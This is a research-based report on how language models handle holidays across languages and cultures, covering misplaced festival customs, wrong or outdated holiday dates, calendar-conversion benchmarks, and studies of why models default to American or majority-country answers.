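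Some later models still get festival customs wrong. Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual in Name Only?*, asked GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 for Urdu stories set in Pakistani culture. Qwen's version of the hare and the tortoise included a competition to make Christmas cards. In another Qwen story, people looked for the new moon in the morning instead of after sunset. These are isolated examples from 123 stories, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

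A story can also name the right festival but reverse the meaning of its symbols. The annotator guide in *TALES* (2025), a study of stories by language models, gives an example in which guests wear black to a Chinese New Year party for good luck. Black suggests mourning at Chinese New Year, and the lucky colours are red and gold.

Models can also catch mistakes about festival customs. In a test case from *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (2025), a model warned that wine glasses might be an unsuitable Diwali gift and suggested alternatives.

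### Beer after prayer

Before the Eid study, researchers had noticed models adding unsuitable items to religious settings. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models in Arabic, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their best-known example, models completed a sentence about going for a drink after Islamic prayer with alcohol, which Islam forbids. Most people in the Arab world would take the drink to be coffee or tea.

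To measure this more systematically, the researchers collected Arabic sentences from Twitter that made sense only with an Arab item, and removed that item. They then compared the probabilities a model gave to each Arab item and each Western item in the gap, so 50 of each make 2,500 pairs. The Cultural Bias Score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the Western item the higher probability. For these sentences, it should be close to 0%.

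Most models scored between 40% and 60%. A model that ignored culture would score about 50%, so the models largely failed to tell which items belonged, rather than always favouring Western ones. They did about as badly on sentences that gave no hint of a culture. Even models trained only on Arabic text had high scores.

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test in nine Asian languages with four newer models whose weights anyone can download, and found the same weakness. In most comparisons, the models preferred the Western item 30–40% of the time, even when only an Asian one fitted. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

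In Arab settings, Naous and Xu found that models chose suitable items more often in English than in Arabic, with bias scores of about 15–30% for names and places. A chatbot may therefore describe an Arab custom better to English speakers than to Arabic speakers. None of these three studies included festivals or tested the leading commercial models of 2025 or 2026, so they are evidence of a general weakness but don't show how often today's chatbots get holidays wrong.

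### When a mistake becomes a religious matter

A mistake about a religious festival can misrepresent what a community believes or present one side of a religious disagreement as settled, while many other mistakes about holidays are only inconvenient.

The egg hunt wrongly linked to Eid is a custom from Easter, which celebrates the resurrection of Jesus. Muslims honour Jesus as a prophet, but most believe that he did not die on the cross, so some families would find the mistake offensive as well as odd.

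Invented scripture is more serious, because a false saying in support of a festival custom could mislead someone about what their faith requires. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) had native Arabic speakers rate six models' answers to 1,623 culturally sensitive questions, 609 of them about religion. When raters gave a low score to Fanar 2.0, an Arabic model that some of the researchers helped to build, 29% of their explanations mentioned errors such as misquoted verses of the Quran or made-up sayings of the Prophet Muhammad. The figure for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 was 6%.

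Another mistake is to treat one faith's festival as everyone's. The Urdu story with the Christmas cards is an example, although it is not impossible, since Pakistan has more than three million Christians, a little over 1% of its population. ChatGPT's Arabic list from 2023 is a clearer case, because it put Christmas first and the two Eids near the end. A chatbot that answered every Arabic question about fasting with Ramadan would also be wrong, because it would ignore Egypt's Copts, who have long fasts before Christmas and Easter. Models can also bring up religion unasked. In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots playing religious financial advisers brought their faith into advice for non-religious clients.

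Members of the same faith can also disagree. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) checks models' essays about Islam against religious sources. One essay described the animal sacrifice at Eid al-Adha as recommended but not obligatory. Most schools of Islamic law agree, but the Hanafi school considers it a duty for those who can afford it. The check therefore found the statement incomplete rather than false. The Hanafi school is the main one in Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh, so the same sentence in Turkish or Urdu would contradict what many readers had learned.

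A second essay said that Islam does not explicitly forbid birthday celebrations but gives them no basis. According to IslamQA, the website used for the check, Muslims may not even accept invitations to them. Other Muslim scholars allow birthdays, so either position alone leaves out part of the disagreement.

Valentine's Day, third on ChatGPT's Arabic list, raises a similar problem because some Muslim authorities oppose it. Malaysia's national fatwa committee ruled in 2005 that Muslims should not celebrate it. Other disputes are not religious. GPT-4's Italian list from 2023 included Australia Day and correctly dated it to 26 January, the date when Britain founded a colony at Sydney in 1788. It is a public holiday, but many Aboriginal Australians call it Invasion Day and mourn or protest. A cheerful description of how "Australians celebrate" would favour one side, so a careful answer would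 include both who celebrates and who objects.

Some people see neutrality as taking sides. In the study by Altinisik and colleagues, secular or Western framing accounted for 28% of the reasons for low scores for Gemini 3.1 and 33% for GPT-5. Complaints about too much neutrality made up another 18% and 14%. But each of the 50 most disputed answers received the lowest possible score from at least one rater and the highest from another. The raters often disagreed about whether an answer should take an openly Arab-Islamic position or present several views. The researchers reported no separate results for holidays. They deliberately chose topics on which Arab and Western views differ, so complaints about ordinary festival questions are probably less common.

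ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion every week, 45% of them about Islam and 34% about Christianity, according to Christianity Daily's *Islam Accounts for 45% of ChatGPT’s Religion-Related Requests, Christianity 34%* (2026). Established news outlets still seem to have reported hardly any complaints about chatbots and religious holidays, and the Dano case is the closest example. These few reports are weak evidence of how often the errors happen, because most people who notice a wrong custom have no reason to contact a newspaper.

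Errors about smaller faiths may be even harder to notice. Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asks how OpenAI recognises and counts questions about modern Paganism in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*. Many Pagans celebrate Samhain on 31 October, the same day as Halloween, so a program that sorts questions by topic could easily mistake a question about one for a question about the other.

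## Wrong dates for fixed and movable holidays

A chatbot can name the right festival but give the wrong date. The holiday lists from 2023 contain many such errors because the models often added dates when asked only for ten public holidays.

The table sorts these errors into five kinds. Wang and colleagues did not classify the errors or make the comparisons with real calendars. They printed the lists in English, so some errors may come from translation rather than the model.

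| Kind of error | Example | Date given | Correct date |
|---|---|---|---|
| American date under a general name | Independence Day, in Indonesian (ChatGPT) | 4 July | 17 August |
| Majority date where another is official | Christmas, in Russian (ChatGPT and GPT-4) | 25 December | 7 January |
| One year's date given as permanent | Easter Sunday, in German (text-davinci-003) | 21 April | 5 April in 2026 |
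| Lunar date that looks Gregorian | Dragon Boat Festival, in Chinese (text-davinci-003) | 05/05 | 19 June in 2026 |
| No clear cause | White Day, in Korean (text-davinci-003) | 21 March | 14 March |

### American dates and majority dates

ChatGPT dates "Independence Day" to 4 July, but an Indonesian reader will think of 17 August. An entry for "American Independence Day" is less misleading because it names the country. GPT-4's Indonesian list has both days but makes the United States the default, with 4 July called "Independence Day" and 17 August called "Indonesian Independence Day".

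Chatbots also use American dates for other holidays with general names. ChatGPT gave Italians two dates for Labour Day, the correct one on 1 May and the American one on the first Monday of September. In Arabic, text-davinci-003 put "World Mother's Day" on 10 May, the American date in 2020, although much of the Arab world celebrates it on 21 March.

The Christmas date in the Russian lists is wrong for Russia but would now be right for a Russian speaker in Ukraine. A good answer in Russian would give both dates and say where each applies.

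### Dates from an old calendar

Six holidays in text-davinci-003's German list depend on the date of Easter, from Good Friday on 19 April to Whit Monday on 10 June. All six dates are correct for 2019, but the list does not give a year. Its date for Easter is 16 days too late for 2026, and the six dates will not be correct again until 2030.

The model made the same mistake in English. Presidents' Day, Memorial Day, Labor Day and Columbus Day always fall on a Monday, and the dates it gave for them also match 2019. The dates it gave for Easter in French and Italian match 2021.

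The Indonesian list does not fit any year:

| Holiday | Date given | Year it fits | Date in Indonesia in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar New Year | 25 January | 2020 | 17 February |
| Vesak | 2 May | None from 2019 to 2022 | 31 May |
| Eid al-Fitr | 5 June | 2019 | 21 March |
| Eid al-Adha | 10 July | 2022 | 27 May |
| The Prophet's birthday | 14 November | None from 2019 to 2022 | 25 August |

A reader can spot the problem without looking up the dates for these years. Eid al-Fitr is the first day of the tenth Hijri month and Eid al-Adha is the tenth day of the twelfth, so they are always 67 to 69 days apart. The list puts them 35 days apart. The Italian list has a similar contradiction, with Carnival on 2 March and Easter on 4 April. Carnival ends 47 days before Easter, so 2 March would be two weeks into Lent, the season of fasting that follows Carnival.

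A change in the law can also make a date obsolete. The Japanese list has Marine Day on 20 July, its legal date from 1996 to 2002. Since 2003 it has normally been the third Monday of July. In 2026 that Monday was also 20 July, so a test that checked only this year would miss the error.

In German, GPT-4 included the year with the dates of movable holidays, so a reader in 2026 could at least see that the dates were old. It correctly gave Good Friday as 7 April 2023, Easter Monday as 10 April 2023 and Whit Monday as 29 May 2023.

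The German, Italian and Japanese lists from text-davinci-003 all have an In-Culture Score of 10, so a perfect score does not mean the dates are usable.

### Lunar dates and dates with no clear cause

The Dragon Boat Festival falls on the fifth day of the fifth Chinese lunar month, usually in June. One list gives the date as "05/05", which is correct in the lunar calendar, but a reader who took it for 5 May would look for the boat races several weeks early. The same list also gives the correct lunar date for the Lantern Festival, "01/15".

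These two dates may be translation errors. Chinese normally uses different words for the fifth day of a lunar month (*chūwǔ*) and the fifth of a Gregorian month (*wǔ rì*), but "05/05" doesn't show which is meant. A translation error would not explain "09/15" for the Mid-Autumn Festival, which falls on the fifteenth day of the eighth lunar month. That date is wrong in the lunar calendar, and in the Gregorian calendar it is right for 2016 but not for most other years.

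In Korean, text-davinci-003 gave the dates of Seollal, the lunar new year, as 30 and 31 December and 1 January. The holiday actually runs from the last day of the old lunar year to the second day of the new one. Lunar months never have 31 days, so the model seems to have moved the festival to the Gregorian new year, which in 2026 was about seven weeks before Seollal. GPT-4's Korean list was more accurate about Chuseok, the autumn harvest festival, giving its date as usually the 15th day of the eighth lunar month.

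Some wrong dates can't be explained by differences between calendars. White Day, a popular custom in which Korean men give sweets to women, falls on 14 March. ChatGPT got the date right, while text-davinci-003 put it a week later. The older model also put Constitution Day (17 July) on 5 May, which is Children's Day. Its Arabic list gives the right day but the wrong month for United Nations Day (24 September instead of 24 October) and World Children's Day (20 July instead of 20 November).

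An apparent date error can also be a badly named holiday. GPT-4's German list puts "Christmas Day" on 26 December, a German public holiday called the second day of Christmas. The model or the translation may have dropped the word "second". In French, text-davinci-003 listed Christmas on both 25 and 26 December, but the 26th is a public holiday only in Alsace and the neighbouring Moselle area.

Almost all the errors with movable feasts come from text-davinci-003, the model that was best at choosing local holidays. ChatGPT generally listed Easter, Eid and Lunar New Year without a date, which avoided wrong dates but would not help someone who asked when Eid was.

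### A test of six calendars

*SPAN* tests whether models can work out such dates. Researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto released it in November 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. Each question involves converting between the Gregorian calendar and either the Chinese, Hebrew, Islamic or Persian calendar or the Shaka calendar, India's national calendar.

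Some questions are about plain dates, such as the Islamic date seven days before 1 July 2020, and others are about festivals. In one festival question, the model is given a day in the Chinese year 2020 and must find the Gregorian date of the Mid-Autumn Festival five years later. It has to move to the Chinese year 2025, recall that the festival is on the fifteenth day of the eighth month, and convert that day to the Gregorian calendar. The answer is 6 October 2025, which is unusually late because that year had an extra month.

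The researchers generated 1,780 questions for each of 21 reference dates (1 July in every fifth year from 1960 to 2060). Of the 37,380 questions, 20,580 were about festivals. They put the questions to six models released in 2024 or early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5.

The models' average accuracy was 34.5%, and none reached 80% for any reference date. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed below 30% for all of them. Accuracy fell sharply for future dates. The models usually wrote 150 to 300 tokens (short pieces of text), so they were trying to calculate the date rather than just naming one. GPT-4o marked the answers, but this probably did not distort the results much, because its marks matched human marks on 1,232 of 1,260 answers.

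Four of the six models did better on festivals than on plain dates, by 2.87 to 12.60 percentage points. The researchers suggest this is because festival dates are common in training text. The choice of questions may also have helped. Seven of the 21 festivals are Gregorian, such as Halloween and Christmas, and the models had to give their dates in all five other calendars. The other 14 only had to be converted to the Gregorian calendar. So about 71% of the festival questions are ones few people would ask, such as "When is Halloween in the Hebrew calendar?"

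Every model was better at converting dates from the Gregorian calendar than to it, by 3.97 to 17.49 points. The festival questions also use the easier direction more often (71% of them, compared with half of the plain-date questions), which partly explains why the models do better on festivals. Someone asking when Eid or Lunar New Year falls needs the harder conversion, to the Gregorian calendar. The test includes the Hebrew calendar but no Jewish or Hindu festivals.

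### When the answer is always yes

Half of the questions ask for a date, and the other half ask whether a given date is correct. The given date is always correct, so a program that answered "Yes" to every question would score 50% on the whole test, well above the models' average.

All six models did better on yes/no questions. The table shows how many percentage points each gained from the yes/no format and from converting in the easier direction.

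| Model | Gain on yes/no questions | Gain when converting from the Gregorian calendar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18 | 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 | 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 37 | 6 |

Scores averaged 18.86 points higher on yes/no questions than on questions that ask for a date. Each format makes up half of the test, so an overall average of 34.5% implies about 25% on date questions and 44% on yes/no questions. Including the easier yes/no questions therefore raised the overall score by about nine points.

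The researchers attribute the gain to the 50% chance of guessing correctly between two answers. But a model may favor one answer, which would change those odds. If Qwen 2.5 tends to agree with whatever date it sees, its score would rise a lot here even if it knew no more about calendars. The test has no questions whose answer is "No", so it cannot distinguish agreement from knowledge. The average of 44% also means that the models failed to confirm the correct date more than half the time.

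The answer key is less reliable for Islamic festivals because its dates come from software that calculates the Hijri calendar, and a calculated date can differ by a day from the one a country observes. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for Islamic topics, handles this by adding a note that actual dates depend on local moon sighting. Allowing a one-day difference would fix most such cases, but the overall score would still be low because the Islamic calendar is only one of the five that models had to convert to or from.

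### Why lunar calendars are harder

*Not All Time Is Gregorian*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, also found that models struggle with non-Gregorian calendars. It covers the Persian, Hijri, Chinese and Hebrew calendars and Vikram Samvat, which is used in Nepal and parts of India. The researchers tested models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by asking them for the dates of events and having them add and subtract dates.

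DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, showed some competence with solar calendars such as the Persian calendar, but its performance collapsed on lunar and lunisolar ones. The abstract gives no scores, so the size of the difference is unclear.

The models tended to rely on Gregorian arithmetic, such as adding or subtracting a fixed number of years. This works for the Persian calendar but not for the Hijri calendar, although both count from 622, the year Muhammad moved from Mecca to Medina. On 21 March 2026, subtracting 621 from the Gregorian year gave the correct Persian year, 1405. The Hijri year was 1447, because Hijri years are shorter and 42 more of them had passed. Finding the day of a festival is harder still, since a model has to track the lengths of the months and, in lunisolar calendars, the extra months.

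### Counting years by emperor

The Japanese calendar should be much easier. It uses Gregorian months and days but counts years from the start of an era, which now changes when a new emperor takes the throne. The Heisei era ended on 30 April 2019 and Reiwa began the next day, so 2026 is Reiwa 8. A new era can also move a holiday. The Emperor's Birthday moved from 23 December in Heisei to 23 February in Reiwa.

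Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, tested eleven models on the Japanese calendar. Five specialised in Japanese, four were trained mainly on English, and the others were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The Japanese models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 converted years between the Japanese and Gregorian calendars almost perfectly, but some of the English models failed even at this.

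Adding ten years across a change of era was harder. Ten years after 19 September in Heisei 27 is 19 September in Reiwa 7, but models often kept counting in the old era and produced years such as Heisei 37, which never existed. The Japanese model llm-jp-3-13b had the best reported results for recent changes, with 99% from Heisei to Reiwa and 82% from Showa to Heisei. The English models scored close to zero even on these. All the Japanese and English models did badly on the 1912 and 1926 changes, and DeepSeek-V3 also had trouble with them.

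Sasaki and colleagues could search the training text of llm-jp-3-13b because its developers had published it. The more often an era's years appeared in the text, the better the model did at moving into that era, with a correlation of 0.996. A correlation based on four changes of era is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the model recalling dates more than calculating them.

In another test, which asked for the birth years of 1,200 Japanese people, every model was more accurate in Gregorian years than in Japanese ones. Some models answered with a Gregorian year even after seeing three examples in the Japanese system. None of the questions concerned holidays, but the results show that a model can give the right year in one calendar and fail to give it in another.

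### Future dates and unfamiliar spellings

Recall may also explain why accuracy drops for future dates. *Benchmarking Multilingual Temporal Reasoning in LLMs* (Mazzia, Pollastrini and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions about Gregorian dates in ten languages. The models calculated intervals between dates about equally well for years from 2025 to 2095, but most did much worse for years after 2050 when asked for the weekday of a date or the first and last day of a week.

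A model can add ten days to any date by the same method, but it may have learned weekdays mainly from text that mentions them, and little text mentions weekdays in years as distant as 2070. The researchers had told the models not to write out their reasoning, which made calculating a weekday harder. Holidays such as Thanksgiving depend on weekdays, so a model could have learned the rule and still give the wrong date. Lists of dates for Eid or Lunar New Year also become rarer for later years, which probably contributes to the drop in *SPAN*.

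A model may recall a date in one language but not in another. On questions about weekdays and weeks, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 98% in Hindi but 38% in English. Mazzia and colleagues suggest that Hindi training text may contain more of the relevant dates, or that the model splits dates differently in the two languages.

In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) studied how models split dates into tokens. Rare words are split into several tokens, while common words are often a single token. Gemma 3, for example, keeps the English "October" whole but splits the Hausa "Oktoba" into three tokens. Dates in the Hijri and Chinese calendars often split badly too, because their month names are less common in training text.

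One study tested 20 models on 15,000 questions in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, a language of West Africa. Some of the Arabic and Hausa questions used Islamic (Hijri) dates, and some of the Chinese ones used lunar dates. Accuracy was generally lowest in Hausa. GPT-4o scored 70.0% in German and 51.7% in Hausa, and the smaller Mistral 7B scored 54.7% and 9.0%.

In Hausa and Arabic, models that broke dates into more pieces did much worse at date arithmetic. The correlation was -0.97 in Hausa and -0.89 in Arabic, but only -0.17 in English. Splitting may not be the main cause, since a model trained on little Hausa text would probably split Hausa words more and also handle them less accurately. Bhatia and colleagues report accuracy by language rather than by calendar, so their results do not show how much harder the Hijri questions were.

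### What newer models may do better

None of these studies reports how the leading commercial models of 2026 handle other calendars. The low average in *SPAN* probably understates what these models can do. OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, scored 59.29% on the same test, and GPT-4o did far better when it could use calendar software. Many current chatbots can both reason at length and use such software.

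Recent tests may omit the dates that matter for holidays. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (November 2026) tested seven models on Gregorian dates and time zones. It did not cover other calendars or holidays whose dates vary by region, but the researchers plan to add both.

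## Why models miss the country the user has in mind

A model that answers a question in Chinese with Thanksgiving may have too little information about Chinese festivals, or it may not use the information it has. In 2023, ChatGPT left out the Dragon Boat Festival but listed it when the question named Chinese culture, so in that case it had the information. Researchers have since compared questions that name a culture with questions that only imply it, using more models and countries, though they have rarely studied holidays alone.

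### The same question with and without a country

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they added "in Japan", it answered green, the usual colour there. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, they call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap.

To measure the gap, they wrote or collected nearly 12,000 items about Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Each had two options, one local and one from elsewhere, usually the United States. Some asked which of two names the user probably had, or which of two cities they probably lived in. Others covered food, drink, traditions and laws. For Turkey, the explicit version was in English and began with a statement such as "I live in Turkey", while the implicit version was in Turkish and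 named no country. The gap is the model's accuracy on the explicit version minus its accuracy on the implicit one.

The researchers tested GPT-4o and six smaller models with downloadable weights. The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points and reached 68 points in Bengali for Aya 8B, a model designed for many languages. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B against 37 for the 8B version, and 22 for Gemma 2 27B against 35 for the 9B version.

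The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, including a harder version with five options, one from each country.

| Country | Two options, no country named | Two options, country named | Five options, no country named | Five options, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 88% | 42% | 86% |
| France | 60% | 90% | 23% | 86% |
| Russia | 55% | 86% | 29% | 91% |
| Turkey | 56% | 91% | 29% | 84% |
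| United States | 60% | 90% | 22% | 85% |

Without a named country, Gemma often did little better than chance, which is 50% with two options and 20% with five. Naming the country raised its accuracy to at least 84%, so it had most of the knowledge it needed.

The last row suggests that an American default doesn't explain the whole gap. Americans asking in English got the local answer no more often than the French asking in French. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that this is because people use English all over the world. Some of the questions are also impossible to answer without a country, since nobody can guess a stranger's name from the language alone. Without context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions, which is arguably the right response.

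The gap also varied by subject. Naming the country raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 43% to 100% on questions about cities, but only from 75% to 86% on an existing set of questions about everyday culture. Holiday questions are more like the culture questions, so the overall figures probably overstate the gap for holidays.

A user can get a local answer without naming the country. When the researchers put a single word, such as "biriyani", "Dhaka", "taka" or "rickshaw" for Bangladesh, in front of the implicit questions, the gap shrank sharply for every model and language.

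### Steering the model's internal activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a new set of numbers. Veselovsky and colleagues looked for which layers determine the country Gemma 2 9B answers for. One layer at a time, they copied the numbers from a question with local context into the model's processing of a question without it.

Copying the numbers at an early layer had little effect, because later layers overwrote the change. Copying them at a late layer made the model give the answer to the question they came from. Between about layers 23 and 30, the copied numbers made it choose the local answer to the new question. The same layers mattered whether the context came from the language or from a sentence naming the country, but the language had a weaker effect. The model seems to treat language as a weak clue to the country.

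The researchers then tried to strengthen the clue directly. They averaged the model's internal numbers over questions that named a country and, separately, over questions that didn't. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector, *v*. While the model was answering, they replaced its numbers *h* at one layer with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change.

When questions offered two options and named no country, steering raised accuracy from 55–62% to 67–78%, still below the 86–91% the model reached when the question named the country. Steering vectors from English questions also worked in other languages, and vectors from questions about names improved answers about cities.

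Averaging the vectors from other countries also helped for a country left out of the average. When the model had only two options, the vector could have helped just by pushing it away from American answers. The five-option version makes that explanation less likely, at least for Russia, where accuracy rose from 29% to 57%. For France, it rose only from 23% to 29%.

Steering could also produce an answer about the wrong country. When the researchers asked for a traditional dance and steered towards Turkey, Gemma described the dabke of Lebanon and Syria. Steering towards Bangladesh produced Bharatanatyam, a dance from southern India. These are single examples, but a model could easily give a neighbouring country's festival in the same way.

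### More uniform and more stereotyped answers

Naming the country had a drawback when the researchers asked for longer texts. They gave models 24 prompts, including one to invent a new holiday, and collected 30 answers to each with and without a country named. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

When the country was named, average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.301 to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. The increase for GPT-4o, from 0.317 to 0.324, was small enough to be due to chance.

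GPT-4o also compared pairs of Gemma's texts. Depending on the language, it rated the explicit text as more stereotyped in 13% to 40% of comparisons and the implicit text in at most about 1%. But it also rated the explicit texts as more faithful to the culture. They apparently contained more local detail of every kind, including clichés. Steered texts were less stereotyped than explicit ones in every language except French. Nobody from the five countries checked these ratings, so they depend on what GPT-4o counts as a stereotype.

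The invented holidays show that steering a model towards a country can produce a cliché. With no country named and no steering, Gemma invented Global Story Sharing Day. When steered towards the United States, it invented National Gratitude Day, a Monday in November with feasts and thank-you cards, much like Thanksgiving. If naming a country in the question has a similar effect on lists of real holidays, a Turkish user who names Turkey would get Turkish festivals, but perhaps only the most famous ones.

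### Newer models and unused clues

The models in that study date from 2024, and none of them reasoned at length before answering. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found a similar gap in newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4. They wrote conversations with hints about the user's country, such as a French shop or the format of a phone number. They then showed the model a picture and asked for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price.

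The models could identify the country about 80% of the time with one hint and almost always with two. The share of answers in the country's own units rose much more slowly as hints were added. Reasoning before answering narrowed this gap, and it nearly disappeared for the larger models when they were instructed to work out the country first. Choosing the right holiday is probably harder than choosing units, because each country has standard units but many festivals.

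### When the knowledge is missing

Unused knowledge can't explain every omission. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) compares what OLMo-7B wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures with the model's training data. For cultures that appeared often in the data, the model produced more items it had memorised in connection with them. For some rare cultures, it produced no such items. It also tended to name very common items whatever the culture, much as ChatGPT listed Christmas and Valentine's Day in most languages.

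Naous and Xu found that models could also have trouble with names of people, places and foods that appeared fewer than ten times in a large collection of web text. The models did best with names that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. A model is likely not to know a village festival that few websites mention. The Mid-Autumn Festival and the two Eids are widely documented, so a model that overlooks them is much more likely to know them but not use that knowledge.

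### How often models fall back on large countries

Mor-Lan and colleagues created *Location Not Found*, a test whose questions name no country, and had annotators translate each question without revealing the country. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for a parliament because "Knesset" would have pointed to Israel. They then collected 2,156 correct answers for countries with at least a million native speakers of the question's language.

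Across all 44 questions, 50% of responses in languages other than English included the American answer. Overlap between the American and correct local answers would account for only 26 percentage points of that. The average excess was 24 points, ranging from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 for Grok 4.

None of the questions is about the date of a festival. The closest are about when the constitution and the declaration of independence were signed. When asked in French about the constitution, one model gave 17 September 1787, the date the US constitution was signed. Answering 4 July to a question in Indonesian about Independence Day is the same mistake.

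The researchers also compared countries that share a language. They divided each country's share of the models' answers by the share it would have if the models favoured no country. A ratio above 1 means the models favour that country.

| Language | Favoured | Neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | United States, Spain, Mexico, Argentina | Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua, El Salvador |
| French | France | Haiti, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali |
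| English | United States | South Africa, New Zealand, Australia |

Countries with more speakers generally had higher ratios. A tenfold increase in speakers went with a rise of about 0.19 in the ratio, and population accounted for 41% of the variation. A Bolivian who asks about holidays in Spanish may therefore be told about Mexico's or Spain's. But the effect was fairly weak for the five calendar questions, where ratios differed from 1 by an average of 0.16, compared with 0.69 for questions about leisure and culture.

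Mor-Lan and colleagues asked the questions again, this time naming the country. The more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were American answers. As models improve, their random errors therefore seem to decrease faster than their American ones.

### English text, English feedback or a vague question

Wang and colleagues blame cultural dominance mainly on the large share of English in training text. They support this with a test of ERNIE, a chatbot that the Chinese company Baidu trained on comparable amounts of Chinese and English. Across all eight topics, ERNIE scored 7.6 out of ten in Chinese, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4. But Baidu's later training probably also differed from OpenAI's, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text.

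Other results suggest that the amount of text is only part of the cause. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that extra training on Arabic text did not move AceGPT-7B's answers to a survey of values closer to those of Arab countries. This is weak evidence about holidays, since the survey had only ten questions, all in English. Miao and colleagues found that when models had no hints and guessed a country, they most often guessed the United States, yet they mostly answered in metric units. The models' choice of units did not simply follow how common the units are online, since in a large sample of web text, metric units were about as common as imperial ones for size and less common for speed.

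English text also doesn't explain why ChatGPT and GPT-4 listed so many more foreign holidays than the older text-davinci-003. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that OpenAI gave the later models more safety training, most of it in English. All three models had learned from human ratings of their answers, so their explanation depends on how much of this training each model received or what it contained.

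*Location Not Found* provides some indirect support. Developers first train a base model to continue text and then train it further to follow instructions. In every model family the researchers compared, the further training increased the excess of American answers. It also made the models list more possible answers, and the two increases were closely correlated (0.95). A model that lists several countries to be helpful seems to include the United States almost automatically. GPT-4's list of different countries' national days for Italians in 2023 looks like an extreme case, although any model asked for ten holidays will give a long list.

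That comparison doesn't show whether the training language mattered. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, show that later training can also make models favour other countries. They asked seven pairs of models which side had acted more justifiably in disputes between two countries. Later training moved all three Western developers' models against China and three of the four Chinese developers' models towards it. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral, but the chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. The models were small and the questions were political, so the results may well be different for holidays.

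Efforts to make a model equally knowledgeable in every language can also make it worse at questions whose answers depend on the country. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) tried four such methods on Gemma 12B in six languages. All four improved general knowledge, by 0.3% to 2.3%, but lowered accuracy on country-dependent questions, by up to 3.4%. This is better evidence of a cause than comparing different companies' products, because the researchers started from the same model each time. However, the losses are far smaller than the drop from text-davinci-003 to ChatGPT.

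A model probably has to guess because the question is vague, and so many of its guesses are American because it was trained on English text. The American answer appears 24 points more often than overlap predicts, which vagueness alone would not explain. But a single word like "Dhaka" helps so much that English text can't be the only cause either.

### Should language decide the culture?

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when the language of a question is its only clue to the user's country. Han and colleagues expect the answer to change with the language. They think a model that gives the American emergency number, 911, in every language has lost variation it should have kept. There is also a practical argument for this, since every question has a language but users often leave out other details about themselves, as *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical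 Questions* (2026) points out.

Models already adapt their answers to the culture associated with the user's language to some extent. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) gave five models 20 requests for advice in six languages, without mentioning any culture. After they translated the answers into English, another model could still match most of them to the culture of the original language. They see a risk in this because the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were also worse, and they think people should get equally good advice in any language.

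The main objection to guessing a user's country from their language is that most large languages are spoken in many countries. A question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Oaxaca or Buenos Aires, according to the paper on medical questions. It could also come from Texas, where Thanksgiving is a public holiday. Han and colleagues had to choose one country per language for their test and chose Spain for Spanish, so an answer that is correct for Mexico could be marked wrong.

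Wang and colleagues acknowledge in Appendix A of their paper that one language can contain several cultures and that even people in the same region can differ. They say their aim was to show that English-speaking culture dominates answers in other languages, and they leave differences within a language to later research. They excluded Spanish, French and Portuguese from their surveys of values because speakers of these languages come from a variety of cultures, but they treated French as a single culture in the holiday test.

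A worldwide list is neutral only if its choice of countries is, and the lists in *Location Not Found* included the United States too often to be neutral. Such a list does avoid guessing where the user lives, which is a possible defence of GPT-4's Italian answer.

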